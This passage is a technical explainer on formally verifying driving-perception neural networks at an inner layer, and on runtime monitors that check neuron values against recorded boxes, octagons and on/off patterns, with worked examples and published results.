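Cheng and colleagues therefore replace S with a region R built from the training data. They run every training image through the network, record the neuron outputs at the cut layer, and choose R to enclose all the recorded outputs. In their example, the first neuron takes values such as 0, 0.1, −0.1 and 0.6, so its range in R is −0.1 to 0.6.

R is only certain to contain c(x) for the training images, so Lemma 2 does not apply. The same argument still shows that if no v in R satisfies both h(v) = 1 and the risk condition on t(v), then no image of a right bend *whose cut-layer values lie in R* leads to an undesired output. This weaker result is an assume-guarantee proof, with the assumption that every image within the operational design domain has cut-layer values in R. A runtime monitor has to check this for each new image while the car drives.

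The proof covers an unseen image of a right bend if its cut-layer values lie in R and the characterizer outputs 1 for it. The image doesn't have to resemble any training image, so it could show a bend in heavy snow on a motorway that Audi's cars never visited. If the first neuron outputs 0.7, the values fall outside R and the proof doesn't cover the image, even if the network handles it well.

The car can detect only one of the two cases in which the proof doesn't apply. The monitor raises a warning when cut-layer values leave R, and the car can then switch to another system. But there is no warning when the characterizer fails to recognise a right bend, because the car has no second source of information about the bend.

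Cheng and colleagues recommend the monitor even without a proof. Neurons near the output represent high-level features of the scene, so an unexpectedly high or low value may mean the training data had gaps or the car has left its operational design domain.

R depends on what the cars recorded. The data came from one segment of the German A9 motorway, driven in different weather and lanes. One segment has a limited number of bends, so many of the right-bend images presumably show the same few bends under different conditions. A car on another road might leave R often, and the proof would then cover little of its driving.

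The variety of such a data set can be measured. In *nn-dependability-kit*, Cheng and colleagues show six photographs of one place on the A9 near Munich-Schwabing and sort them by weather, time of day, lane, curvature and road surface. These five categories allow 72 combinations, so the six photographs cover 8.3%. Complete coverage becomes unrealistic as categories are added, since 40 categories with two values each give more than a trillion combinations. The toolbox therefore also counts pairs, such as "rainy" with "left-bending", and the six photographs contain 32 of the 57 possible pairs. It can also propose which scene to record next, in this case a cloudy night on a dry road that bends right, with the car in the inner lane. Cheng and colleagues do not report the number of images or any coverage of this kind for the data behind the waypoint proofs.

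### Why a box fails and differences help

The simplest region is a box. Cheng and colleagues found that a box alone was often not enough for a meaningful proof, so in some cases they also recorded the smallest and largest difference between neighbouring neurons in the layer.

An invented example with two neurons shows the effect. Suppose the steering command is 2(n2 − n1), where n1 and n2 are the neurons' outputs and a positive value means left. The training data consist of four images.

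| Image | n1 | n2 | n2 − n1 | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Both neurons range from 0 to 1, so the box contains the point n1 = 0, n2 = 1, where the steering command is 2, five times the largest value in the data. If the risk condition is "steering is at least 1", the proof fails because of a combination of values that the network never came close to producing.

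The difference n2 − n1 ranges from −0.1 to 0.2. Adding this constraint limits the steering command to at most 2 × 0.2 = 0.4, and the proof succeeds. The region is now a diagonal band covering 27.5% of the box. It still allows images that nobody recorded, such as one with n1 = 0.8 and n2 = 1.

The smaller region also covers fewer images. An image with n1 = 0.2 and n2 = 0.6 lies inside the box but outside the band, so the monitor must raise a warning. Each added constraint makes the proof easier but the assumption stronger. An engineer who kept adding constraints until only the recorded lists remained could prove any rule that the training images satisfy, but the proof would only be a test on those images.

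Difference constraints come from the analysis of ordinary software. Miné's *The Octagon Abstract Domain* describes regions built from constraints of the form ±x ± y ≤ c, where x and y are variables and c is a constant. They are called octagons because, with two variables, such a region has at most eight edges. Boxes are a special case, as are regions that limit only single variables and differences between variables. The two-neuron band above is of this second kind, which was in use before octagons.

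Octagons are a compromise between precision and the use of memory and time. For n variables, a box takes memory and time proportional to n, while an octagon takes memory proportional to n² and time proportional to n³. General polyhedra, which allow any linear inequality, are the most precise, but according to Miné, their memory use in practice is exponential in n.

Cheng and colleagues used only neighbouring pairs of neurons, which takes far less computation than a full octagon. A layer of 100 neurons has 4,950 pairs, of which 99 are neighbours, and the usual training software computes all 99 differences in a single instruction on the graphics processor. This efficiency matters because the monitor has to repeat the calculation for every image.

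Constraining only the differences between neighbouring neurons can miss tighter relations between other pairs. If the cut layer is fully connected, as layers near the output often are, the order of its neurons is arbitrary. Swapping two of them along with their weights leaves the network's function unchanged, so there is no reason to expect neighbours to rise and fall together more than other pairs do. For pairs that aren't neighbours, the solver can only add up the limits on the differences between the neighbours that connect them. If n2 − n1 and n3 − n2 each lie between −0.1 and 0.2, then n3 − n1 lies between −0.2 and 0.4. If the recorded values of n3 − n1 never went beyond ±0.05, the solver would need a separate constraint to use that tighter range.

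For neurons that exclude each other, like the pair in the first section, the engineer would have to record sums of their outputs, which a full octagon includes.

The toolbox can also compute octagons from the weights, but the difference constraints in the waypoint proofs come from recorded images, so the monitor has to check them too.

### What the solver could and could not prove

Cheng and colleagues used a region built from the A9 data to prove that the Audi network cannot suggest steering to the far left when the road bends to the right. The proof applies only when the cut-layer values lie in the region and the characterizer recognises the bend.

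The researchers could not prove that the network never suggests steering straight ahead in a right bend. They suspect that the main reason is an inherent limitation of the network. If so, the network suggests steering straight in some right bends and the rule is false. But the proof may also have failed because the region still contains combinations of values that no image produces, or because the characterizer is slightly wrong near its border.

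The rule itself may also be too strict. In a very gentle right bend, the correct waypoint is almost straight ahead. Whoever labels the images has to choose a cutoff between "straight" and "bending right", and whoever writes the risk condition chooses another cutoff for the output. To prove the rule, every list of values on the "bending right" side of the first cutoff has to lead to an output on the safe side of the second. If the risk condition is "far left", the gap between the two is wide enough that small errors of the network or the characterizer don't matter, but if it is "straight", there is hardly any gap. The cruise-control properties in the previous section had a similar problem at the border between near and far. Restricting the rule to strong bends would create a gap. The introduction to the waypoint paper does mention strongly bending roads, but the reported results mention only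 bending.

The four-page paper describes its evaluation as preliminary and doesn't report solving times, the cut layer, or the number of neurons after that layer. The results show that the method can produce a conditional proof for an industrial camera network, but not how much computing this took or how much more a larger network would need.

### A property that the cut layer does not contain

For traffic in adjacent lanes, the method failed before a proof could begin, because the characterizer did no better than chance.

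Cheng and colleagues use the information bottleneck theory to explain this, saying that the network discards information not needed for its output, but they did not test the explanation. One test would be to train the same characterizer at earlier layers. If the explanation is right, the characterizer should work there, since the input pixels show the other cars. If it performs no better, the problem may lie in the characterizer or its training data.

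Moving the cut towards the input would make the proof harder. Earlier layers usually have more neurons, so the solver has to handle more of the network, and a region with more dimensions leaves more room for impossible combinations of neuron values. The suitable cut layer therefore depends on the rule, since a layer that is late enough for a proof about bends may be too late for one about other vehicles.

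If the cut layer really contains no trace of the neighbouring cars, two images that differ only in a car on the left would produce almost the same cut-layer values and hence almost the same waypoint. The network could then satisfy the safety rule "never suggest moving left when there is a car on the left" only by never suggesting a move to the left. This fits Cheng and colleagues' expectation that someone could construct a counterexample for such rules by collecting more data or deliberately altering images, though they did not construct one.

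### The 1 − γ guarantee

Real characterizers make mistakes, so Cheng and colleagues also consider how much of the proof still holds when the characterizer doesn't generalise perfectly. They divide all images into four groups. The percentages below are an invented example.

| | Right bend | No right bend |
|---|---|---|
| Characterizer outputs 1 | α = 18% | β = 4% |
| Characterizer outputs 0 | γ = 2% | 76% |

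The proof doesn't need to cover the images in group β, but including them can at worst make it fail. The images in group γ are the problem, because they show right bends but the solver left them out. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the safety claim holds with probability 1 − γ, which is 98% in this example. They add that if the characterizer misses some of its own training images, the network's output for those images must be safe, which the engineer can check by running the network.

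The figure of 98% refers to all images, including the 80% that show no right bend and to which the rule doesn't apply. The characterizer recognises 18 out of every 20 right bends, so the proof covers α/(α + γ) = 90% of them. The guarantee, 1 − γ, is higher when right bends are rarer. If only 1% of images showed a right bend and the characterizer missed the same share of them, γ would be 0.1% and the guarantee would be 99.9%, but the proof would still cover only 90% of right bends.

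In the extreme case, the characterizer always outputs 0, so the solver finds no v with h(v) = 1 and "proves" any rule for any network. If 1% of images show a right bend, γ is then 1% and 1 − γ is 99%, even though the proof covers no right bends. The only remaining check is the condition on the training images, which amounts to an ordinary test. The share of right bends that the characterizer misses, γ/(α + γ), is therefore a better measure of what such a proof leaves out than γ.

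Even this share has to be estimated from a sample. If the characterizer recognises all of 300 independently chosen right bends, we can be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of right bends in general. Consecutive video frames aren't independent, however, and 300 of them may show a single bend. The distribution of the misses also matters. A wrong waypoint may barely affect a controller that averages over several frames if the characterizer misses one frame in ten throughout every bend. But if it misses every frame of one bend in ten, the proof covers none of the car's path through that bend.

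Neither number includes images whose cut-layer values leave the region R. Those are a separate gap, although the monitor at least reports it.

The characterizer's misses are also unlikely to be harmless, because it reads the same neuron outputs as the network's last layers. If a shadow or a repaired road surface in a right bend causes the earlier layers to produce values typical of a left bend, the characterizer outputs 0 and the last layers produce a suggestion to steer left. The proof remains correct because it never covered this image, but the car still steers left in a right bend. The proof can find errors that arise after the cut layer, but an error in the earlier layers can both remove an image from the proof and cause the dangerous output. There is therefore more reason to suspect dangerous outputs for the images in group γ than for a random sample of right bends.

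### Separate networks for the input condition

One remedy is to use a separate network to identify what the image shows. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, call this a specification network. In their example, a car has to brake for stop signs. If f is the driving network and g is a network trained to detect stop signs, the rule is "if g(x) is yes, then f(x) is decelerate". They consider it crucial to train g on different data from f, and preferable to give it a different architecture too, to avoid systematic errors. They suggest that regulators or testing organisations could supply such networks as references. They write that they know of no earlier work on neuro-symbolic verification, although the waypoint paper had already used a trained classifier to state the input condition.

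Because g reads the image itself, it could also detect cars in adjacent lanes, even if the driving network discards that information. But the solver must then handle both networks from the pixels onwards. Xie and colleagues tested the idea with small networks. For traffic signs, they reduced the images to 256 input values and used a classifier with three inner layers of 12 neurons each and a specification network with three inner layers of 5 each. They tested ten types of sign with each of five sets of networks. In every case, their tool proved that when the specification network detects a certain sign, the classifier names the same one. They believe that the low resolution made this possible. For handwritten digits, the corresponding rule failed in every case except one, in which the tool ran out of time.

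A proof that starts from the pixels again allows the unrealistic counterexamples that the region R was meant to exclude. Xie and colleagues propose excluding them with an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input. An autoencoder poorly reproduces images unlike its training data, so the rule can be limited to images with a small reproduction error. This condition has the same purpose as R, but the solver checks it as part of the proof. A monitor would still have to check it on the road to determine whether the proof applies to the current image.

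*Generate and Verify* (2020) takes the opposite approach and adds a trained network, the decoder, before the network under test. The decoder turns a few meaningful numbers into an image, which the network under test takes as input. For a road, the numbers could be the curvature and the car's position in the lane, and the engineer could again write the input set as inequalities. The proof covers only images the decoder can produce, so if the decoder never produces shadows, the proof does not cover bends with shadows.

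*Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues, 2024) also starts its proofs at an inner layer, but for image classifiers and without labelled images. It uses CLIP, a model trained on pictures with captions, which turns both images and texts into lists of numbers that can be compared. A fitted linear map with a constant offset translates the classifier's inner neuron outputs into CLIP's lists, so a caption such as "a photo with wheels" can serve as the characterizer. Rules can then be stated in terms of such captions, for example "if the classifier answers truck, wheels are more strongly present than ears". The characterizer can still be wrong if CLIP or the map is inaccurate.

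*Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (2022) uses patterns of neuron activity as the specification instead of a human description of the input. In its experiments, a single pattern was enough to certify a significant fraction of unseen inputs. These patterns resemble the region R more than the characterizer, because they define a set of inputs that the network processes similarly but don't indicate what those inputs show.

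### When the region or the network changes

As a car drives, it will keep encountering images outside R. Each one is a reason to enlarge R, but the old proof doesn't cover the added part. In *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, Cheng and Yan (2020) studied how much of the old proof an engineer can reuse.

Cheng and Yan used a one-tenth-scale model car that follows a track with a camera. Its network receives an image of 224 × 224 pixels and outputs a number between 0 and 1, the horizontal position of the next waypoint in the image. As with the Audi network, the proof leaves out the earlier layers. It starts directly after the convolution layers, mainly because verification tools could not handle the whole network. The proof covers a box made from the recorded minima and maxima plus a safety margin. Whenever the car produced a value outside the box, they expanded the box to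 include it and proved the property again.

The method saves work by storing the ranges that the first proof computed for every layer. If the enlarged input box still produces values inside the stored ranges two layers later, the rest of the old proof remains valid. In the paper's example, the network has two inputs, each between −1 and 1, and a neuron in the second layer has a stored range of 0 to 12. When the upper limit of the inputs rises to 1.1, recalculating with boxes gives a maximum of 12.4, which is outside the stored range. An exact MILP calculation over just those two layers gives 6.2, so the old range was loose enough to contain the values from the larger input set.

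On the model car, proving the property again for an enlarged box took between 0.16% and 5.27% of the original time in four trials. After further training of the last layers, it took 4.19%, 4.68% and 8.52% in three cases and 37.52% in the fourth. For this second set of figures, Cheng and Yan counted only the slowest part of each proof, which assumes that all parts run in parallel. They kept the convolution layers fixed throughout. If further training had changed those layers, the same images would have produced different values at the cut layer, and the recorded box could not have been reused. In the Audi method, the engineer would also have to train a new characterizer.

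The model-car study has no characterizer, so its property applies to every image in the box. The property can limit where the waypoint may lie on the track as a whole, but it can't require different outputs in left and right bends. Enlarging the box after every warning also needs care, because a value outside the box may come from a dirty lens rather than a new but harmless scene. Once the box includes that value, the monitor no longer reports it. The new proof shows that the output stays within the permitted range, but the waypoint may still be wrong for that image.

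An engineer can also take the inner layer into account during training. Cheng (2019), in *Towards Robust Direct Perception Networks for Automated Driving*, did this for a network that locates the centre of the car's lane. For each training image, the procedure varies every neuron output at a chosen inner layer by up to κ and penalises the network if its answer can then differ from the label by more than a tolerance Δ. If the penalty for a training image reaches zero, the network's answer is within Δ of that image's label for any other image whose values at this layer are within κ of the training image's values. The region is now a collection of small boxes, one around each training image's values at this layer, and the labels replace the characterizer.

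In the experiment, Δ was 10 pixels and κ was 0.01. Cheng trained 20 networks, took the best six, and trained them further with the new penalty. He then measured how strongly he had to alter an image to shift the answer by 80 pixels. For some of the six networks, many images needed a stronger alteration than before, but for others little changed. The penalty never reached zero over the whole training set, so the guarantee could hold only for individual images. Cheng notes that even a perfectly trained network of this kind has no guarantee for images in the operational design domain that are far from the training data.

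## Checking neuron values while the car drives

The proof for the Audi network covers only images whose cut-layer values lie in the region recorded from earlier drives. Images from a new drive may have values outside this region, so a runtime monitor has to check each image's values against it.

When the region is a box, Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, extend each neuron's recorded range at both ends by a small margin δ, which the engineer can tune. If the solver finds no undesired output in the extended box, such an output can occur only together with an alarm. (In the Audi method, this applies only to images that the characterizer recognises.)

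The monitor can't check the network's answer directly, because no correct answer is available for comparison while the car drives. Cheng and colleagues list indirect checks, such as comparing the answer with another sensor's data, applying physical laws, or looking for implausible jumps between successive images. These checks work for any perception software, whereas checking neuron values is specific to neural networks.

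### What should follow an alarm

*Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, 2020) proposes that, after an alarm, the car restrict its driving function or switch to a more conservative manoeuvre. *LFA* (Keser and Knoll, 2026) mentions a human takeover and a minimum risk manoeuvre, which might mean stopping at a safe place. The right reaction depends on what else the car has available. Audi's network was a standby, so if its monitor raises an alarm while the main system is working, the car only has to register that the standby is unavailable. If the standby has already taken over, an alarm leaves the car without a system it can rely on, so it needs another option, such as a controlled stop.

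The reaction must also be quick. In an example from the 2023 tutorial, the perception system processes 10 images per second. At 130 km/h, a car travels 3.6 metres between two images, so it travels about 18 metres while a monitor waits for five suspicious images in a row.

Engineers can also use the alarms afterwards. According to Cheng and Yan, the safety guidelines ISO TR 4804 and UL 4600 suggest monitoring abnormal cases, either in the car or later from recordings, and engineers should then improve the network. After each alarm on their model car, Cheng and Yan enlarged the region and produced a new proof.

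### On/off patterns

Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, presented at the DATE conference in 2019, designed a monitor for classifiers. It ignores how large a neuron's output is and records only whether the neuron is on (above zero) or off. The method has five steps:

1. Choose the neurons to monitor, in a ReLU layer near the output. If the layer is too large, keep the neurons that most strongly influence the score of the class in question, as measured by the derivative of the score with respect to the neuron's output. For the last layer before the scores, this derivative is usually just the connecting weight.
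2. Run the training images through the finished network again. For each class, collect the on/off patterns of the images that the network classifies correctly.
3. Store the patterns of each class in a binary decision diagram (BDD), a chart of yes-or-no questions about one neuron after another.
4. Widen the stored set by adding every pattern that differs from a recorded one in at most γ neurons. The number of differing neurons is called the Hamming distance.
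5. During driving, look up each new pattern in the diagram of the class that the network has chosen, and warn if it is missing.

In an invented example with four neurons and one allowed flip, the training data contain two correctly classified images of a stop sign. Their neuron outputs are (0.8, 0.5, 0, 0) and (0.6, 0.9, 0, 0.3), which give the patterns 1100 and 1101. In both, neurons 1 and 2 are on and neuron 3 is off. Neuron 4 can be either on or off, so the diagram contains tests for only the first three neurons.

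To allow one flip, the BDD software drops each neuron in turn from the stored patterns and combines the results. If it drops neuron 1, for example, it adds 0100 and 0101. The widened set contains eight of the 16 possible patterns, namely all those that meet at least two of the three conditions "1 on", "2 on" and "3 off". Four new images, all classified as stop signs, then give these results:

| Neuron outputs | Pattern | Flips to the nearest recorded pattern | Warning |
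|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0, 0, 1.5 | 1001 | 1 | no |
| 0.4, 0, 0.3, 0 | 1010 | 2 | yes |
| 0, 0, 0.7, 0.1 | 0011 | 3 | yes |
| 9.0, 0.1, 0, 0 | 1100 | 0 | no |

With two allowed flips, the set grows to 14 of the 16 patterns, so the monitor hardly ever warns. Another weakness, shown in the last row, is that the monitor records only that a neuron is "on", even when its output is 9.0, ten times the largest output in the training data.

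The diagram saves much space because it merges branches that continue in the same way. The eight patterns of the widened set need only four questions. A plain list would grow quickly, because in a layer of 40 neurons each recorded pattern has 820 others within two flips. A lookup in the diagram takes at most one question per neuron. But the diagram's size depends on the order of the questions, and finding the best order is NP-complete. Cheng and colleagues put the practical limit at about 200 neurons.

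They tested the monitor on two standard image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and GTSRB (German traffic signs). For MNIST, they monitored all 40 neurons of the last inner layer. For GTSRB, they built a monitor only for the stop sign and used a quarter of the layer's 84 neurons. The MNIST network misclassified 1.19% of its validation images, and the GTSRB network misclassified 3.27%.

| Images | Allowed flips | Images with a warning | Share of warnings that were real errors |
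|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% |
| MNIST | 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% |
| MNIST | 2 | 0.6% | 31.66% |
| GTSRB, stop sign | 0 | 32.92% | 10.13% |
| GTSRB, stop sign | 1 | 15.0% | 19.44% |
| GTSRB, stop sign | 2 | 7.08% | 41.17% |
| GTSRB, stop sign | 3 | 4.58% | 54.54% |

The warnings clearly carry information, since only about 1.2% of the MNIST monitor's warnings would have coincided with errors if it had warned at random. But the rising percentages in the last column don't show how many errors the monitor misses. Multiplying the two columns for MNIST and dividing by the error rate shows that the monitor flagged about 69% of the errors when no flips were allowed, 37% when one was allowed and 16% when two were.

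The stop-sign results look better but come from few images. The percentages exactly fit a set of 240 images, with 79, 36, 17 and 11 warnings, of which 8, 7, 7 and 6 were errors. If the set is that size, the 54.54% in the last row means six errors in 11 warnings. Cheng and colleagues also tried the monitor on the vehicle selector for motorway driving but report no figures for it.

### Boxes and difference constraints

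An on/off monitor cannot supply the assumption for a proof like the one for the Audi network, because a pattern such as "neurons 1 and 2 on" sets no upper limit on either neuron's output. The solver could use arbitrarily large values and would usually find an undesired network output. A box sets these limits and would detect the output of 9.0 in the table above.

But a box misses unusual combinations, such as n1 = n2 = 1 in the two-neuron example from the first section. An on/off monitor that allows no flips rejects this combination. Difference constraints miss it too, but an octagon rejects it.

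The cost depends mainly on how many pairs of neurons the monitor compares. The counts below are for a layer of 100 neurons.

| Monitor | What it can miss | Work per image |
|---|---|---|
| On/off patterns | unusually large outputs | up to 100 questions, if the diagram fits in memory |
| Box | unusual combinations | 200 comparisons |
| Box with differences between neighbours | unusual sums, and combinations of distant neurons | 398 comparisons |
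| Octagon | combinations that involve three or more neurons | 20,000 comparisons |

*Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019; published 2020) presents box monitors developed independently of the Audi work. They are meant to detect novel inputs, such as a kind of traffic sign that the network has never learned. For each class, the method collects the neuron outputs of the correctly classified training images, sorts them into clusters, and draws a box around each cluster. These small boxes leave out much of the empty space that one large box would include. The monitor accepts an answer if the new values lie in any box of the class the network chose.

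The researchers trained networks on some of the classes in a dataset and used inputs from the remaining classes as novel inputs. On MNIST, monitoring 10,000 test images with boxes in four layers took 2 seconds on a laptop, compared with 121 seconds for octagons in one layer. The boxes also detected more novel inputs and raised fewer false warnings. Monitoring on/off patterns in one layer took 17 seconds, and for a layer of 84 neurons the computer used up its 8 GB of memory while building the diagram.

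*Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (2021) also uses boxes rather than more complex shapes because boxes take less computation to build, store and check. Boxes suit the detection of novel inputs, but the extra constraints of a more complex shape can be worth the extra computation in a proof. Cheng and colleagues found that a box alone was often too loose for the Audi network. Even the octagon monitor needed only about 12 milliseconds per image, which is fast enough for 10 images per second, although the layers of a car network may be larger.

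### Provably robust monitoring

Cheng installed a monitor on a car in a laboratory, where a neural network computed waypoints on a small race track. He found that tiny changes in lighting over the day caused false alarms by pushing neuron values slightly outside the recorded region, even though the car was inside its operational design domain and nothing unusual had happened. He considers a false-alarm rate of around 1% unacceptable for automated driving.

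His remedy, published at DATE 2021, is to calculate how far to widen the region instead of using a fixed margin. The engineer chooses an earlier layer and a tolerance Δ. For each training image, the method lets every output of the earlier layer vary by up to Δ in either direction, computes a range guaranteed to contain the resulting values at the monitored layer, and records this range instead of the single value.

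For example, a monitored neuron might compute max(0, 2a − b) from two outputs a and b of the previous layer. For a training image with a = 0.5 and b = 0.4, an ordinary monitor records 0.6. If a and b can each vary by Δ = 0.1, the neuron's value can range from 2·0.4 − 0.5 = 0.3 to 2·0.6 − 0.3 = 0.9, and the robust monitor records this range. On/off monitors can use the same method. If the range includes values on both sides of the threshold, the monitor accepts both "on" and "off" for this neuron. Cheng also describes a finer version that distinguishes four ranges of values per neuron, with minimum/maximum and on/off monitors as special cases.

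The monitor is guaranteed not to warn about a new input if some training input produces outputs at the earlier layer that are all within Δ of the new input's outputs there. The earlier layer can be the image itself, in which case Δ limits the change in each pixel.

The guarantee covers only one kind of false alarm. It does not cover whether the monitor warns about an input far from all training data, or whether the network's answer is correct. The computed ranges are usually wider than necessary, so the monitor may also accept values that no small change could produce.

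On the race track, the share of false alarms fell from 0.62% to 0.125%. According to Cheng, the monitor still detected darkness, a construction site and ice on the track about as often as before, but he gives no detection rates. Some of the monitors he tried raised no false alarms but also very few justified ones.

If these rates are per image, a system that processes 10 images per second would raise a false alarm every 16 seconds on average at 0.62%, and every 80 seconds at 0.125%. A car could hardly hand control to the driver that often. False alarms probably come in clusters, which would make the interruptions rarer but longer.

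### Familiar values with a wrong answer

An answer can be wrong even when the neuron values lie inside the recorded region. In the MNIST results with two allowed flips, the monitor classified the patterns of about 84% of the misclassified digits as familiar. Henzinger and colleagues point out that a value inside a box need not belong to the same class as the recorded ones, although any value outside it certainly differs from them.

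Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that researchers should judge monitors by how many of a network's wrong answers they catch rather than by how well they recognise unfamiliar images. In one example, a network classifies 93.7% of unaltered test photographs correctly. A perfect detector of unfamiliar images accepts all of these photographs, including the 6.3% the network gets wrong. When the researchers brightened the photographs by a factor of 2, accuracy fell to 80.4%. A detector that counts the brightened photographs as unfamiliar rejects them all, although the network classifies about four out of five correctly.

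One study tested six monitors, including *Outside the Box*, with two types of network and 27 sets of unfamiliar images. It concluded that very good results on unfamiliar images can give a false impression of safety, and that such tests do not identify the monitor that catches the most errors.

A formal proof supports a stronger conclusion than familiarity alone, but only about the rule that the solver proved. Even when the neuron values are inside the region, the Audi network may suggest steering straight ahead in a right bend. If the cut layer contains no information about a car in the next lane, a monitor that reads the same neurons cannot detect that car.

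### Driving perception in 2025 and 2026

Recent monitors for driving perception are mostly classifiers. Engineers train them to predict when the detector will miss an object, using neuron outputs for many images, each labeled with whether the detector missed one. These monitors target errors directly, as Guérin and colleagues recommend, but they have no formal guarantee.

*TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) monitors a network that detects road users from laser scans. It summarises the outputs of several layers by statistics such as the mean and the maximum, and feeds short sequences of these summaries to a small network. In the nuScenes test scenes, the detector missed at least one road user in the area ahead of the car in 15.25% of frames. The best monitor reached an AUROC of 0.704, which is the probability that it rates a random frame with a miss as more suspicious than a random frame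 without one. Chance would give 0.5.

When the monitor is set to catch 80% of the frames with a miss, it also raises false alarms on 50% of the other frames, and only about 22% of all its alarms would be justified. When it is set to catch 95%, it raises false alarms on 76% of the other frames. Yatbaz and colleagues therefore describe the monitor as a supervisory signal to combine with other evidence, not as a safety mechanism in its own right.

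Keser and Knoll, from the supplier Aumovio and the Technical University of Munich, report better figures for camera detectors. Their monitor reached an AUROC between 0.72 and 0.91 on two collections of driving images and missed between 3% and 21% of the frames with errors, depending on the detector and the collection. They do not report the corresponding false-alarm rates, so the monitor's performance in a car is hard to judge. Some apparent false alarms were due to incomplete labels, such as when the detector correctly found a distant vehicle that nobody had labelled.

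In *TRIM*, early and middle layers gave the best signal for detecting errors, and the layer closest to the output gave the weakest. Proofs like the one for the Audi network start near the output. If the *TRIM* result holds for other networks, a car may need one monitor near the output to check the proof's assumption and another at earlier layers to detect errors.

Researchers are also still developing box monitors. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) adds convolutional layers and measures distances instead of only checking whether values lie inside the box. It is not specific to driving. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) treats detecting unfamiliar inputs as only one part of monitoring, since the car must also check its sensor data, the flow of data between components and the network's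 response time.

### One region for the proof and the monitor

If a monitor only has to detect unfamiliar images, engineers can choose whatever region of neuron values gives the best results in tests. They have less freedom if a proof also assumes that the values stay inside that region. The solver then has to cover every value the monitor accepts, so widening the region to avoid false alarms makes the proof harder.

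The steering example from the previous section shows how far an engineer may be able to widen the recorded range without losing the proof. The steering command was 2(n2 − n1), the recorded differences n2 − n1 ranged from −0.1 to 0.2, and the risk condition was "steering is at least 1". If the engineer widens the range by δ at both ends, the largest possible command is 2(0.2 + δ), so the proof succeeds for any δ below 0.3. With δ = 0.25, the image with n1 = 0.2 and n2 = 0.6 no longer triggers an alarm, and the command stays at or below 0.9. If the risk condition is "steering is at least 0.5", δ has to stay below 0.05, and the same image triggers an alarm again.

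An engineer can therefore widen the region step by step until the proof fails, then use separate drives to measure how often the monitor raises false alarms with the widest region that passed. If false alarms are too frequent, the remaining options are to prove a weaker rule, choose a different cut layer or retrain the network. Cheng suggests studying how to train networks that are easier to monitor.

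Some common ways of reducing false alarms are incompatible with the proof. For example, the 2023 tutorial describes a monitor that allows a small number of neurons to be outside their ranges, so it can fail to raise an alarm when the proof's assumption is violated. To use this monitor, the engineer would have to prove the rule for the larger set of values it accepts.

Cheng's robust region fits the proof better because the solver can use the same computed ranges. If the proof succeeds on them, it covers every input within Δ of a training input, and none of these inputs triggers an alarm. Clustering also helps the solver because it can check each small box separately, but the monitor will raise more alarms than with one large box.

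Collecting more data reduces false alarms but can invalidate the proof. New recordings can enlarge the region but never shrink it, so a single image with the sun in the lens may add values for which the rule does not hold. The engineer then has to decide whether that image belongs to the operational design domain or should trigger an alarm.

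## Rules between visual concepts: traffic-sign digits and pedestrian body parts

Safety requirements concern things in the scene, such as digits, arms and pedestrians, but an engineer cannot tell from a recorded range of neuron values what an image shows. In *Concept Enforcement and Modularization as Methods for the ISO 26262 Safety Argumentation*, Schwalbe and Schels (2020) proposed a way to connect neuron values to things in the scene. They worked at the automotive supplier Continental and wanted to provide evidence for a safety case under ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for cars.

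Schwalbe and Schels start from the point that a formal rule needs defined terms. For a network that takes a list of vehicles as input, the inputs provide terms such as "distance" and "speed". A camera network has only pixels as input and a few class names as output. They suggest taking the missing terms from the inner layers, because a network often learns to represent things that it never has to output. For instance, a classifier for speed-limit signs has to tell the digits apart.

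### Concepts as directions

Let v be the list of neuron outputs at some layer. A concept embedding is a vector w of the same length for which the weighted sum

w·v = w1·v1 + … + wn·vn

correlates strongly with the presence of the concept in the image. Together with a threshold t, it gives a yes-or-no answer: the concept counts as present if w·v > t. The points where w·v equals t form a hyperplane that divides the layer's output space into a "concept" side and a "no concept" side, and w is perpendicular to it.

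Suppose a hypothetical layer has two neurons, with w = (0.6, 0.8) and t = 1. The outputs (1, 1) give w·v = 1.4, so the concept is present. The outputs (1.5, 0) give 0.9, so the concept is absent, even though the first neuron is more active. A concept embedding is therefore a relation between neuron outputs, and a rule about two concepts relates two such sums. Since w·v > t is a linear inequality, a solver can use it directly. The input property characterizer for the Audi network is a similar attachment, but it may contain its own ReLU neurons.

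To find w, the engineer labels images by whether they show the concept, records the layer's outputs, and trains a linear classifier on them without changing the network. Earlier research had found that some concepts correspond to a single neuron, that similar concepts have similar vectors, and that many entries of w can be zero. Schwalbe and Schels derive three measurements from the definition. The strength of the correlation measures how well the layer represents the concept in general, w·v measures how strongly the network detects it in one image, and the derivative of the network's output along w measures how much the concept contributes to the decision.

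### From a list of concepts to enforced rules

The proposed workflow has five steps:

1. Choose concepts and relations that matter for the task. Good candidates are those that generators of synthetic road scenes already use, and those that researchers have found inside networks for similar tasks.
2. Build a formal language out of them.
3. Write rules in this language. They may come from physics ("pedestrians usually don't fly"), from hierarchies ("a head usually belongs to a pedestrian") or from safety limits ("trajectories keep safe distance from obstacles").
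4. Verify the rules with an existing solver.
5. Enforce the rules that fail, for example by retraining the network on the counterexamples or by adding a penalty for violations to the training objective.

The third step is difficult because a proof allows no exceptions, and two of these example rules contain the word "usually". Heads also appear on posters and behind windscreens, so a strict version of the rule about heads would be false. Another example, that pedestrian detection should work equally well for any colour of clothing, compares performance across many images, so it cannot be written as a rule about a single image.

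Schwalbe and Schels also want to cut the network into smaller parts at well-represented concepts, so that engineers could check each part separately. Their experiment tests only whether one can find usable concept embeddings. It does not cover cutting up the network or steps 2 to 5.

### Digits on traffic signs

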